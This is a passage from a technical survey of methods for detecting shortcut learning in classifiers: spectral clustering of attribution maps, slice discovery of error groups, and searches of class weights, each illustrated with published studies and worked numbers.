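where $S$ holds the similarity of every pair of maps and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the rest. One way to measure the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The auditor chooses $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the similarity falls off.

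Suppose the class has only six X-rays. Four maps highlight the wrist and two highlight the hospital tag. Similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between the groups, and no map is linked to itself. A group of $n$ identical maps contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and $n-1$ eigenvalues of $n/(n-1)$, so the wrist group adds 0 and three values of 1.33, and the tag group adds 0 and 2. In order, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 2. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two clusters.

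Real maps don't separate as cleanly. If the similarity between the groups is 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.35, 1.31, 1.31, 1.31 and 1.71, which still indicates two clusters. If it is 0.5, they become 0, 0.92, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.33. The largest jump then comes after the first eigenvalue, so the auditor would find only one cluster, even though two of the six maps still highlight the tag.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

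In the best-known result, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They examined both on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps often highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

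Editing the photographs confirmed the suspicion. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on the horse pictures, they got four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding scenery. They had already noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, so this tested whether SpRAy could find a known pattern.

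The better evidence is a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the photographs at the borders, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Large jumps in the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" led the researchers to a cluster of maps that highlighted the padding. They then padded the images differently, which strongly changed the network's output. This is one cue in one network, but it shows that sorting the maps can reveal something that reading them one at a time did not.

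A map can also be odd because of what it leaves out. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Pinball, and its maps gave no weight to the flippers. The network was steering the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the game's penalty. This is a fault if its owners want a player that could also play well on a real table, but not if they only want a high score in this game.

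### Larger datasets

By 2020, researchers had mostly used SpRAy on datasets of a few hundred images, and it still took a lot of manual work. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues automated more of the procedure so they could apply it to ImageNet, the Adience collection of face photographs, and the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion images.

They also connected the search to concept tests. Once a cluster suggests a cue, its images can serve as the examples such a test requires.

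Anders and colleagues compared SpRAy with Spectral Signature, an earlier method for finding deliberately poisoned training images. It takes the model's internal activations $a(x)$ for every image with a given label, subtracts their average $\hat{a}$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image then gets the outlier score

$$\tau(x) = \big((a(x) - \hat{a}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

This suits poisoning because an attacker typically adds a trigger to a picture from another class and changes its label, so the picture looks out of place in its new class. The horse tag, by contrast, appears on pictures that do show horses. Anders and colleagues argue that cues like the tag influence the model less and are harder to detect, since the genuine features of the class are also present.

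### Brain scans without skulls

Researchers who train networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans often begin with skull-stripping, in which software deletes everything outside the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, suspected that this step created an artificial edge around the brain that networks could rely on. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same small network design on eight versions of the scans. These were the original grey-level scans and three black-and-white conversions that removed the contrast between kinds of tissue, each with and without the skull.

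With the original grey levels, accuracy averaged 71.1% on whole scans and 81.6% on stripped ones. On stripped scans in black and white, accuracy was still between 78.1% and 81.6%, so removing tissue texture made little difference. Most of the weight in the attribution maps for the stripped scans was on the edge of the brain.

Each version had its own network, so these accuracies show that a network can do the task without texture, but not that the network trained on grey levels did. The maps provide some evidence that it did. Maps from the network trained on stripped grey scans had an average correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from the stripped black-and-white versions, but only 0.13 with those from whole grey scans.

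Whether this reliance is unjustified is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker, so the outline carries real information. Tinauer and colleagues call it a shortcut because preprocessing creates the sharp edge and because the networks make little use of changes in the tissue itself. Their tests on scans from two Austrian studies raise a more practical objection. The network for stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while the one for whole scans stayed about the same, at 72.3%. Stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes of the Austrian scans relative to the training data. However, the patients came from one study and the healthy people from the other, so other differences between the studies may have affected these figures.

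The study used SpRAy, but its main finding came from a suspicion the researchers already had. The one surprise from the clustering was that, for whole scans in the harshest black-and-white conversion, the maps in one of three clusters highlighted regions of the skull, which should have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers could follow this up by altering the skull in those scans and checking whether the model's answers change.

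### Rerunning SpRAy on known cues

In an audit of ordinary data, nobody knows how many cues the data contains, so missed cues go unnoticed. Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study gives a better idea of what gets missed because they knew which cue to expect in each dataset. They wanted to use SpRAy to label every training image by the cue it carried, since many methods for repairing a model need such labels and they knew of no other broadly suitable alternative to labelling by hand.

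Four of the five datasets had 1,000 images each for training and validation, in two equal classes. In the symmetric version of each, the cue had one value in 98% of one class and the opposite value in 98% of the other, which left ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values, and only the other had ten exceptions. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural link between the label and the follicle's size.

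Class and cue together divide each dataset into four groups. This table gives the share of correct cue labels in whichever group SpRAy labelled worst:

| Task | Cue | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | background brightness | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| Smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 20.0% | no usable labels |
| Blond or not | sex | no usable labels | no usable labels |
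| Cancer in tissue slides | colour cast from the hospital | 72.7%, one class only | 64.5% |
| Maturity of a follicle | size | 63.4% (natural data) | |

Weak reliance may explain part of the failure on sex, since the two networks that classified hair colour still got 38% and 41% of their worst group right. Weak reliance cannot explain the failure on the watermark, because the networks that classified smiles got only 7% and 1% of their worst group right.

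To get these results, Delzer and Bender tried many settings and inspected the output with the cue in mind. They doubt that someone searching without knowing the cue could have reproduced them. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. The network layer from which they took the attributions mattered most. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, and one of the last layers worked best for most other cues. The clarity of the maps did not indicate how good the clusters would be, since readable maps of faces often led to poor clusters while rougher maps of the squares led to good ones.

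The table probably understates how useful SpRAy could be to an auditor, because labelling every image is harder than drawing attention to a cue. On the symmetric smiling dataset, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group for bold watermarks, and only six of them had one. But bold watermarks were still ten times as common in that group as in the whole unsmiling class, where ten of the 500 faces had one. A person looking through the 30 pictures might or might not have noticed the watermark.

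Some of the failures could have revealed real shortcuts. In the symmetric tissue dataset, SpRAy grouped slides by a black bar that covered part of the image, and in the hair dataset it often grouped faces by background colour. The black bar occurred only on healthy tissue in the sample, so it is a plausible shortcut, and an auditor with no particular cue in mind would have wanted to know about it. Delzer and Bender treated both features as distractions from the cue they were looking for, and they had no labels to check whether the network relied on either.

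### Turning explanations into words

A sound recording has no picture for a person to glance at, and listening to hundreds of clips is slow. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, published a pipeline in September that describes the explanations in words:

1. Divide a clip into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes.
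2. Train a simple model to predict the output from which pieces were silent. The importance it gives each piece is the attribution map, which runs along time.
3. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
4. Have six audio-language models (systems that take in sound and produce text) describe what remains.
5. For each of the six, give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class and ask for five concepts that recur in the class and are absent from others.
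6. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six sets of descriptions support.

The pipeline needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. To test it, Bolaños and colleagues chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each pair they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the second sound, and another on clips without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse on clips that lacked the second sound. By that measure, four of the five classifiers had learned one:

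| Target and planted sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Concepts reported (support out of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
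| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", so an auditor would have had to listen to the clips to identify it. Bolaños and colleagues counted no false alarms, because the pipeline reported no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one, and none of the planted sounds for the five classifiers trained without them.

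Four shortcuts is a small sample. Three successes out of four gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 95% (by Wilson's method), and no false alarms among six classifiers is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The scoring was also lenient, because it checked only for the expected concepts. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline also reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Crowd noise was common in those clips, and the beeps were probably music cut short, but "explosion" came from applause that was misheard and described as an explosion. An auditor who didn't know the answers would have had to investigate all three.

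The voting rule did not filter concepts reliably either. "Explosion" got the three votes it needed, but only one of the six audio-language models described "wind", so it fell short. That model, Audio Flamingo Next, gave the expected concept for all ten classifiers on its own, but an auditor could not have known beforehand which of the six to trust.

### How a cue escapes the search

Some cues, such as a hospital's staining of tissue slides, have no location, and a map that gives weight to the whole slide does not show that the tint is the reason. Attributions from deeper layers can help because they separate features by their place in the network instead of their place in the image. But a person cannot read those maps as pictures and has to guess the cue by comparing the images in a cluster. Cues that fill the image can still be easy to find, as background brightness was in Delzer and Bender's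 tests, where it was the easiest cue. They suggest that success depends on whether the maps within a group share a consistent pattern that differs from the other groups. Sex shows in a face through different combinations of hair, brows, chin and make-up, so it leaves no single pattern.

Rare cues are easy to miss. Suppose that 10 of 500 maps highlight a tag, and that similarity is 1 within each group and 0.02 between groups. Each of the ten maps then has a total similarity of 9 to the others in its group and 9.8 to the 490 maps outside it. The first three eigenvalues are 0, 0.52 and 1.00. The largest jump comes after the first, which indicates a single cluster and hides the tag. In the six-map example, this didn't happen until the similarity between groups reached 0.25. Auditors can reduce the problem by linking each map only to its nearest neighbours, but if they use more than nine neighbours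 per map, the ten maps must again link to maps outside their group.

An auditor can miss a cue because it is on every image. If all the pre-puberty films carry the hospital tag and the model uses it on all of them, their maps are alike and form one cluster. The tag is easy to see in that cluster, but an auditor who opens only the small or unusual clusters will miss it.

Clusters can also follow the layout of the images. SpRAy compares shrunken maps position by position, so the same tag in two different places produces two dissimilar maps. This is presumably why the horse tag formed separate clusters for upright and wide pictures. Similarly, X-rays of left and right hands could form separate clusters even though the model reads the same bones in both. Turning all the hands the same way before the analysis would remove that difference, but an auditor would have to anticipate the problem. One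 of Delzer and Bender's plotting methods also tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which could suggest strategies that the model does not have.

Searching attribution maps for unexpected patterns assumes that the maps reflect what the model uses, but controlled tests have cast doubt on this for some kinds of cue. Anders and colleagues also cite evidence that someone can alter a model to produce almost any map without changing its answers. Maps that show nothing suspicious should therefore not reassure an auditor who doesn't trust the model's owners.

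Finally, somebody has to recognise that the pattern is odd. Most people would question a source tag. The hurdles in the horse pictures are harder to judge because a horse beside a hurdle looks normal, yet a classifier that needs the hurdle will fail on a horse in a field. For the brain scans, a reader has to know that the highlighted region is skull and that Alzheimer's disease does not show there. Some cues are invisible even to experts, so a person can inspect the right cluster and see nothing wrong.

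## Searching for groups of similar errors

Instead of studying a model's explanations, an auditor can study its mistakes. A bone-age model that relies on the hospital tag will misread older hands that carry the tag, and those mistakes share a feature that its other mistakes lack. *Slice discovery* is an automated search for such groups. It needs a trained model and a set of labelled inputs that the model did not train on, usually the validation set, and it has four steps:

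1. Embed the inputs, which means turning each one into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar numbers.
2. Cluster the inputs by content and error together, so that each group contains similar inputs that the model gets wrong in the same way.
3. Describe each group in words, such as "older hands with a tag".
4. Check the description on new data, by collecting other inputs that fit it and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

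A developer can sometimes use a group of errors to repair the model without naming the cue, but an auditor needs a description of the cue to judge whether the model's reliance on it is justified.

### Clustering the model's own features

*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of this search. It groups inputs by their activations in the network's last layer before the output, building a tree by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. It then cuts the tree where the clusters are most distinct, keeps the clusters whose accuracy is below two-thirds of the model's overall accuracy, and shows them to a person with their attribution maps.

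To test UDIS, Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles on celebrity photographs in which they had linked smiling to black hair. The network was 93% accurate on test data, so a cluster counted only if its accuracy was below 62%. In the worst clusters, the maps highlighted the hair. On ordinary photographs, UDIS also revealed that a network predicted a cup when the image contained a screen, and a bed when it contained a teddy bear. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the method succeeds. Krishnakumar and colleagues also note that UDIS can find only correlations that lower accuracy on the test data.

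### How Domino groups errors and names them

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) changed all three automated steps. It embeds the inputs with a cross-modal model, which is trained on inputs paired with text. For ordinary photographs, this model is CLIP, which SemanticLens also uses. Domino needs only the audited model's predictions, not its internals.

To cluster the inputs, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. For each group $j$ it estimates

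- the group's share of the data, $\pi_j$;
- the mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ of a normal distribution over the embeddings, with density $\mathcal{N}$;
- the proportion $p_j(c)$ of its inputs whose true label is class $c$;
- the proportion $\hat{p}_j(c)$ of its inputs that the model assigns to class $c$.

If input $i$ has embedding $z_i$, true label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat{y}_i$, Domino chooses these quantities to maximise

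$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\;\mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\,\big[\,p_j(y_i)\;\hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to content. In an invented example, the model reads an X-ray of an older hand as pre-puberty. Group A consists mostly of such errors, and the model predicts "pre-puberty" for 90% of it. Group B consists of older hands that the model mostly reads correctly, and it predicts "pre-puberty" for 5% of them. The groups are the same size and have the same true labels, but the X-ray's content is 20 times as probable under B. With $\gamma = 1$, the odds that the X-ray belongs to A rather than B are $(0.90/0.05)/20 = 0.9$, so B is slightly more likely. With $\gamma = 10$, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the odds are more than 100 billion to one in favour of A. A high $\gamma$ therefore produces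 groups of similar errors, but the inputs in each group may have less content in common.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which predictions and labels differ most, as measured by $\sum_c |\hat{p}_j(c) - p_j(c)|$. A group scores zero if the model is always right, but also if the model swaps two equally common classes every time, because the class proportions still match. Starting each group from a single combination of true label and prediction makes such groups less likely.

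To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class, so that the description doesn't just repeat the class name. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For ImageNet, Domino chose from phrases consisting of "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

This step is harder in medicine. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained other embeddings on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and used the reports as the phrases for describing groups of errors. This assumes that the reports mention the potential cues. Radiologists have little reason to write about a hospital tag, so an embedding trained on their reports may barely represent it, and there may be no phrase that describes it.

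### Domino's test results

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case included a trained model and a known group of inputs on which the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower than on the rest. In 706 cases, they had made the label correlate with another attribute, and the group consisted of inputs where the two disagreed. In the others, the group was rare or had many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph cases, the first phrase Domino gave as a description named the group or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the kind of group.

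Some of Domino's failures may not be real, because a trained model can have other weak spots that nobody labelled, and Domino may have found those instead. But its results for shortcuts are weaker than the overall figure suggests. On photographs where the label was correlated with an attribute, a much simpler baseline that sorted the inputs by true label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. That makes sense for a two-class task with one strong cue. If a classifier uses water to predict "waterbird", most of the landbirds it misclassifies will have water behind them, so sorting by label and prediction already groups these errors together. The mixture model was more useful for rare groups and wrong labels.

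### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice is only useful if someone can work out what is wrong with it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with Domino and PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot also clusters by content and error, but uses a different embedding and algorithm. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and picked five: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the network's errors, 60 slices in all.

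Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, a student looked at up to 20 photographs, with the errors marked, and wrote down one group on which the network seemed to do worse. Three students described each slice, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

Johnson and colleagues then checked each hypothesis against photographs of the same object. They used CLIP to find photographs that might fit the description, inspected them by hand, and kept up to 40 that did. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of photographs of the object. They found at least 15 suitable photographs for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44. The results therefore provide little evidence about descriptions of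 rare groups.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot together, 61% were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%.

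The most important finding for auditors is that hypotheses fitting more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods search for errors. Suppose a network recognises 85% of all trains and 85% of trains in snow. In 200 photographs of trains in snow, it would make 30 errors, and a method could collect 20 of them into one slice. Every photograph in the slice would show a train in snow, even though snow makes no difference to the network's accuracy.

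A correct hypothesis in this study also doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut. For one slice, all three students wrote that the network did worse on broccoli on pizza. If that is true, the network may rely on broccoli's usual surroundings, or small pieces under cheese may be hard to see. To find out which explanation is right, an auditor has to change the surroundings and keep the broccoli the same.

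### Writing the descriptions first

Some newer methods start with descriptions and then look for groups of images that fit them and have many errors. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to list attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and then to tag every image. It then searches combinations of tags and reports those on which the tested model's accuracy is more than 20 points below its average. It skips any combination with fewer than ten images, along with all more specific combinations, since adding a tag cannot make a group larger.

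HiBug2 reported 1,086 slices for a network that distinguished five kinds of bear, and 11,357 for the smallest of four networks that estimate people's poses. One of the bear slices consisted of white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the network tended to confuse with polar bears. Nobody can investigate that many slices, and some are probably due to chance. The bear network was 78% accurate on its test set. If a slice of ten images is no harder than average for such a network, there is still about a 5% chance that the network will get five or more of them wrong, which is enough errors for HiBug2 to report the slice. Larger slices are less likely to be reported by chance.

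*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test to filter descriptions of possible error groups. A language model proposes some descriptions from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and derives others from captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. The test uses data already at hand, so an auditor still has to check the remaining descriptions on new data.

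Zhang and colleagues tested their method, GH-ESD, on object-detector failures that experts had sorted into 21 groups. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten best-matching items in a discovered slice that belong to the true group. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63. GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions, of which 74% were rated relevant, compared with 3,666 and 36% for HiBug2. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the relevance, and it had also written GH-ESD's descriptions.

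GH-ESD scored 0.62 with general knowledge alone and 0.21 with descriptions drawn from the data alone. This suggests that prior knowledge is very useful even in a search that starts without a named cue. But the experts had defined many of the groups by familiar difficulties that a language model can easily guess, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A language model would be much less likely to guess that one hospital tags its younger patients' films. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, which removed the unrelated errors that an auditor would normally have to sort through.

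Progress on older benchmarks is mixed. On bird photographs where the background correlates with the kind of bird, Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for both Domino and GH-ESD. On NICO++, a harder collection where objects correlate with their surroundings, Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27 and GH-ESD 0.64 to 0.69. A 2023 method called FACTS already scored 0.56 to 0.62, so most of that gain came before 2025.

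Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, tested Domino on the same bird task and got 0.53 with an ordinary network. A likely reason for the difference is the validation data. The task's official validation set has many counterexamples because the link between bird and background doesn't hold there. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where it does. This is closer to a real audit, where the cue is unknown and so nobody has balanced the data for it. They also found that only 5% of Domino's whole slice belonged to the true group, so a person who looked at the top ten images would have had a much too favourable impression of the rest.

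CB-SLICE, the paper's own method, scored 0.78 to 0.83 on the birds. It works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then use those to predict the answer. It groups the misclassified images by the concepts that contribute most to the errors. One group contained landbirds on water that the model classified as waterbirds, mainly because it wrongly predicted "medium size", a trait that mostly belongs to waterbirds in this dataset. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so an auditor who blamed only the background would have missed part of the problem.

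Konforti and colleagues also show that descriptions from a separate model can mislead. Domino's description method suggested "man" for one group of misclassified photographs of women. CB-SLICE avoids this problem by using the audited model's own concepts, but somebody has to supply those concepts, and in the bird task the supplied concepts included the background. The high score therefore doesn't show whether CB-SLICE can find a cue that nobody listed, only that it can pick one out from a list.

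### No counterexamples, no slice

Better clustering and better descriptions do not remove the main limitation of slice discovery. A shortcut causes errors only where the cue and the label disagree, so the data must contain such counterexamples. If a share $q$ of inputs breaks the correlation, a random sample of $n$ inputs contains none with probability $(1-q)^n$. For one input in 1,000 and a sample of 1,000, that is

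$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

In more than a third of such samples, then, no slice can reveal the shortcut, whatever the method. A single counterexample is rarely enough either. UDIS requires at least five images in a cluster and HiBug2 at least ten in a slice. At one counterexample per 1,000 inputs, an auditor would need the following sample sizes:

| Counterexamples required | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of having them |
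|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | about 9,200 |
| 10 | about 15,700 |

Even these sizes assume that the model gets every counterexample wrong and that the method puts them all in one group. If every pre-puberty film carries the hospital tag and no other film does, no sample from that source will contain a counterexample, however large it is. Slice discovery would still return groups of errors, such as hands close to the boundary between two age classes, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that these were the model's only problems.

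Most of the tests described here avoided this difficulty. In Domino's test cases, the correlation between label and attribute ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. If each is present in half of the inputs, they disagree in 40% of inputs at a correlation of 0.2 and in $(1-0.8)/2 = 10\%$ at 0.8. Domino's 36% success rate is therefore little evidence about cues with one exception in 1,000, which leave far fewer counterexamples. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that slice discovery is also particularly difficult when the correlation is weak. A model gains less from relying on a weak cue.

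An auditor can look for counterexamples outside the validation set. HiBug2, by Chen and colleagues, predicts slices that the validation set might lack, either by swapping a tag in a known slice for a similar one or by prompting GPT for combinations of tags that might cause confusion. In image classification, the network's performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% lower than its overall performance with the first approach and 18.4% lower with the second. The predictions can guide the collection of new images, but they depend on GPT's knowledge of the task, so the audit relies partly on domain knowledge.

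An auditor can also generate new inputs. *FailureAtlas* (2025) criticises earlier slice discovery for being "bounded by passive evaluation datasets" and looks for failures in image generators by actively choosing the prompts. An auditor could similarly generate or edit images to test a classifier, though someone would have to decide which features to vary. If the auditor has only the original hospital's films and doesn't know that the tag matters, they need a method that works without counterexamples, such as searching the model's weights and internal features.

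## Searching the model's weights and internal features

A shortcut that a model has learned is in its weights even if no test image contradicts it. If every pre-puberty film carries the hospital tag, the bone-age model makes no mistakes that reveal the shortcut, but something in the weights still has to connect the tag to the class. An auditor with the weights can look for that connection directly. TCAV and SemanticLens also look inside a model, but they start from concepts the auditor has listed. Three newer methods try to work without such a list, and they need no labels saying which inputs contain the cue.

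### Concepts near the class weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method now called BEE, earlier versions of which were called ConceptDrift and then WASP. The method trains a single linear layer on top of a foundation model, which is a large model trained on general data that developers adapt to their own tasks. For images, the foundation model was CLIP. Each class has its own list of weights in the linear layer, and an image's score for a class depends on how similar the image's position in CLIP's space is to those weights. The weights are therefore a point in the same space in which CLIP represents phrases, so an auditor can check which phrases lie close to them.

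1. Set each class's starting weights to the position of its name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train the layer on the labelled images and leave CLIP unchanged. The weights move from the name towards whatever helps to predict the label.
3. Use a captioning model to describe the training images, and extract key phrases from the captions.
4. Remove words that refer to any of the classes. A language model does most of this, and WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of which things, catches what it misses. (For ImageNet, the researchers used WordNet alone.)
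5. Score every remaining phrase for every class, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

With $w_k^*$ as the trained weights of class $k$ and $M(c_i)$ as the position of phrase $c_i$, the score is

$$s_{k,i}^{+} = w_k^{*\top} M(c_i) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{*\top} M(c_i).$$

In an invented example, "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire-truck weights and 0.05 to those of the least similar class, so it scores 0.25. "Outdoors" has similarities of 0.30 and 0.24, so it scores 0.06. To choose a cut-off, BEE plots the smoothed scores from highest to lowest, draws a straight line between the two ends, and cuts where the curve is furthest below the line. This selects phrases that score well above the others, but their effect may still be small.

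The formula uses the final weights without subtracting the initial ones. A phrase that CLIP already placed close to "fire truck" can therefore score highly even if training never moved the weights towards it. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally determine whether a correlation comes from the new dataset or the foundation model. The distinction matters for repairing the dataset, but less for auditing the classifier, which has the shortcut in either case.

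### The peafowl and the fire truck

On ImageNet, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this and two other links by generating 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the suspected cue. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts.

| Animal | Cue added | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Wrong class that BEE predicted, with cue |
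|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

Without the cue, the classifier never chose the wrong class listed in the last column. The peafowl result is very clear because almost every error was "fire truck" and no picture contained a fire truck. In the two dog tests, the classifier gave more than half of the pictures with the cue a wrong class other than the one listed, so part of the drop in accuracy may have other causes, such as a smaller dog or the chair that the newspaper prompt also asked for.

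The shortcut is real, but the size of its effect depends on the pictures. Păduraru and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to make 20 more pictures of a peafowl with a firefighter, and the classifier got half of them right. All its errors were again "fire truck", and photographs from a news search gave similar results. The 95% interval for 10 out of 20 is about 30% to 70% (by Wilson's method), far above the 5.3% in the larger test, whose pictures all came from one image generator.

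BEE analyses a layer that the auditor has trained, so its results are only suspicions about any other classifier. Păduraru and colleagues gave the peafowl pictures to many other networks trained on ImageNet. With firemen present, one published version of ResNet-50, a common network design, classified 30.1% correctly, and another classified 80.1% correctly. A few of the largest networks scored above 99%. An association in the training data therefore doesn't determine how much a particular model relies on it.

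### How well BEE does against other methods

Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE with three alternatives. B2T takes keywords from misclassified validation images, SpLiCE looks for concepts that are common in one class and rare in others, and Lg has a language model propose concepts from captions. They compared the methods indirectly, by adding each method's phrases to CLIP's text prompts, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and measuring accuracy on the group of bird photographs that CLIP classified worst. Accuracy was 35.2% with plain prompts, 46.1% with Lg's phrases, 48.1% with those from B2T or SpLiCE, and 50.3% with BEE's. Differences this small are weak evidence about how well each method detects unjustified assumptions, because they also depend on how well its phrases work in a prompt.

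A more useful test removed the counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, from the data. Păduraru and colleagues retrained the layer with a penalty for placing any class closer than the others to a flagged phrase. This table shows accuracy on the worst group:

| Training | Birds | Blond hair | Offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Penalty with random phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
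| Penalty with BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

The gains on birds and comments are good evidence that BEE can find useful cues without counterexamples. Lg's phrases also raised accuracy on birds to 50.4%. None of the methods made much difference for hair colour, where the planted cue was sex.

BEE also works on text. In notes from chest examinations, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised recall for normal notes by 2.1% and lowered it for notes with a disease by 2.2%. This confirms a weak shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues tested only a few of BEE's suggestions in this way, so their results do not show what share of them such tests would confirm.

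### Gradient probes

An auditor often has a finished classifier that was not built on CLIP. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case that leaves the classifier unchanged and needs a set of images with ordinary class labels. The method divides the classifier's activations into concepts, then checks which concepts would change if the classifier's mistakes were corrected.

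To find the concepts for "waterbird", the auditor takes every image that the classifier calls a waterbird, cuts it into patches and records the activations that each patch produces in a late layer. These activations are never negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table of activations $A$ as

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0,$$

where each column of $W$ is a concept direction and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Concepts can only add to one another, never cancel, so each tends to stand for something visible, such as feathers or waves. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class for photographs.

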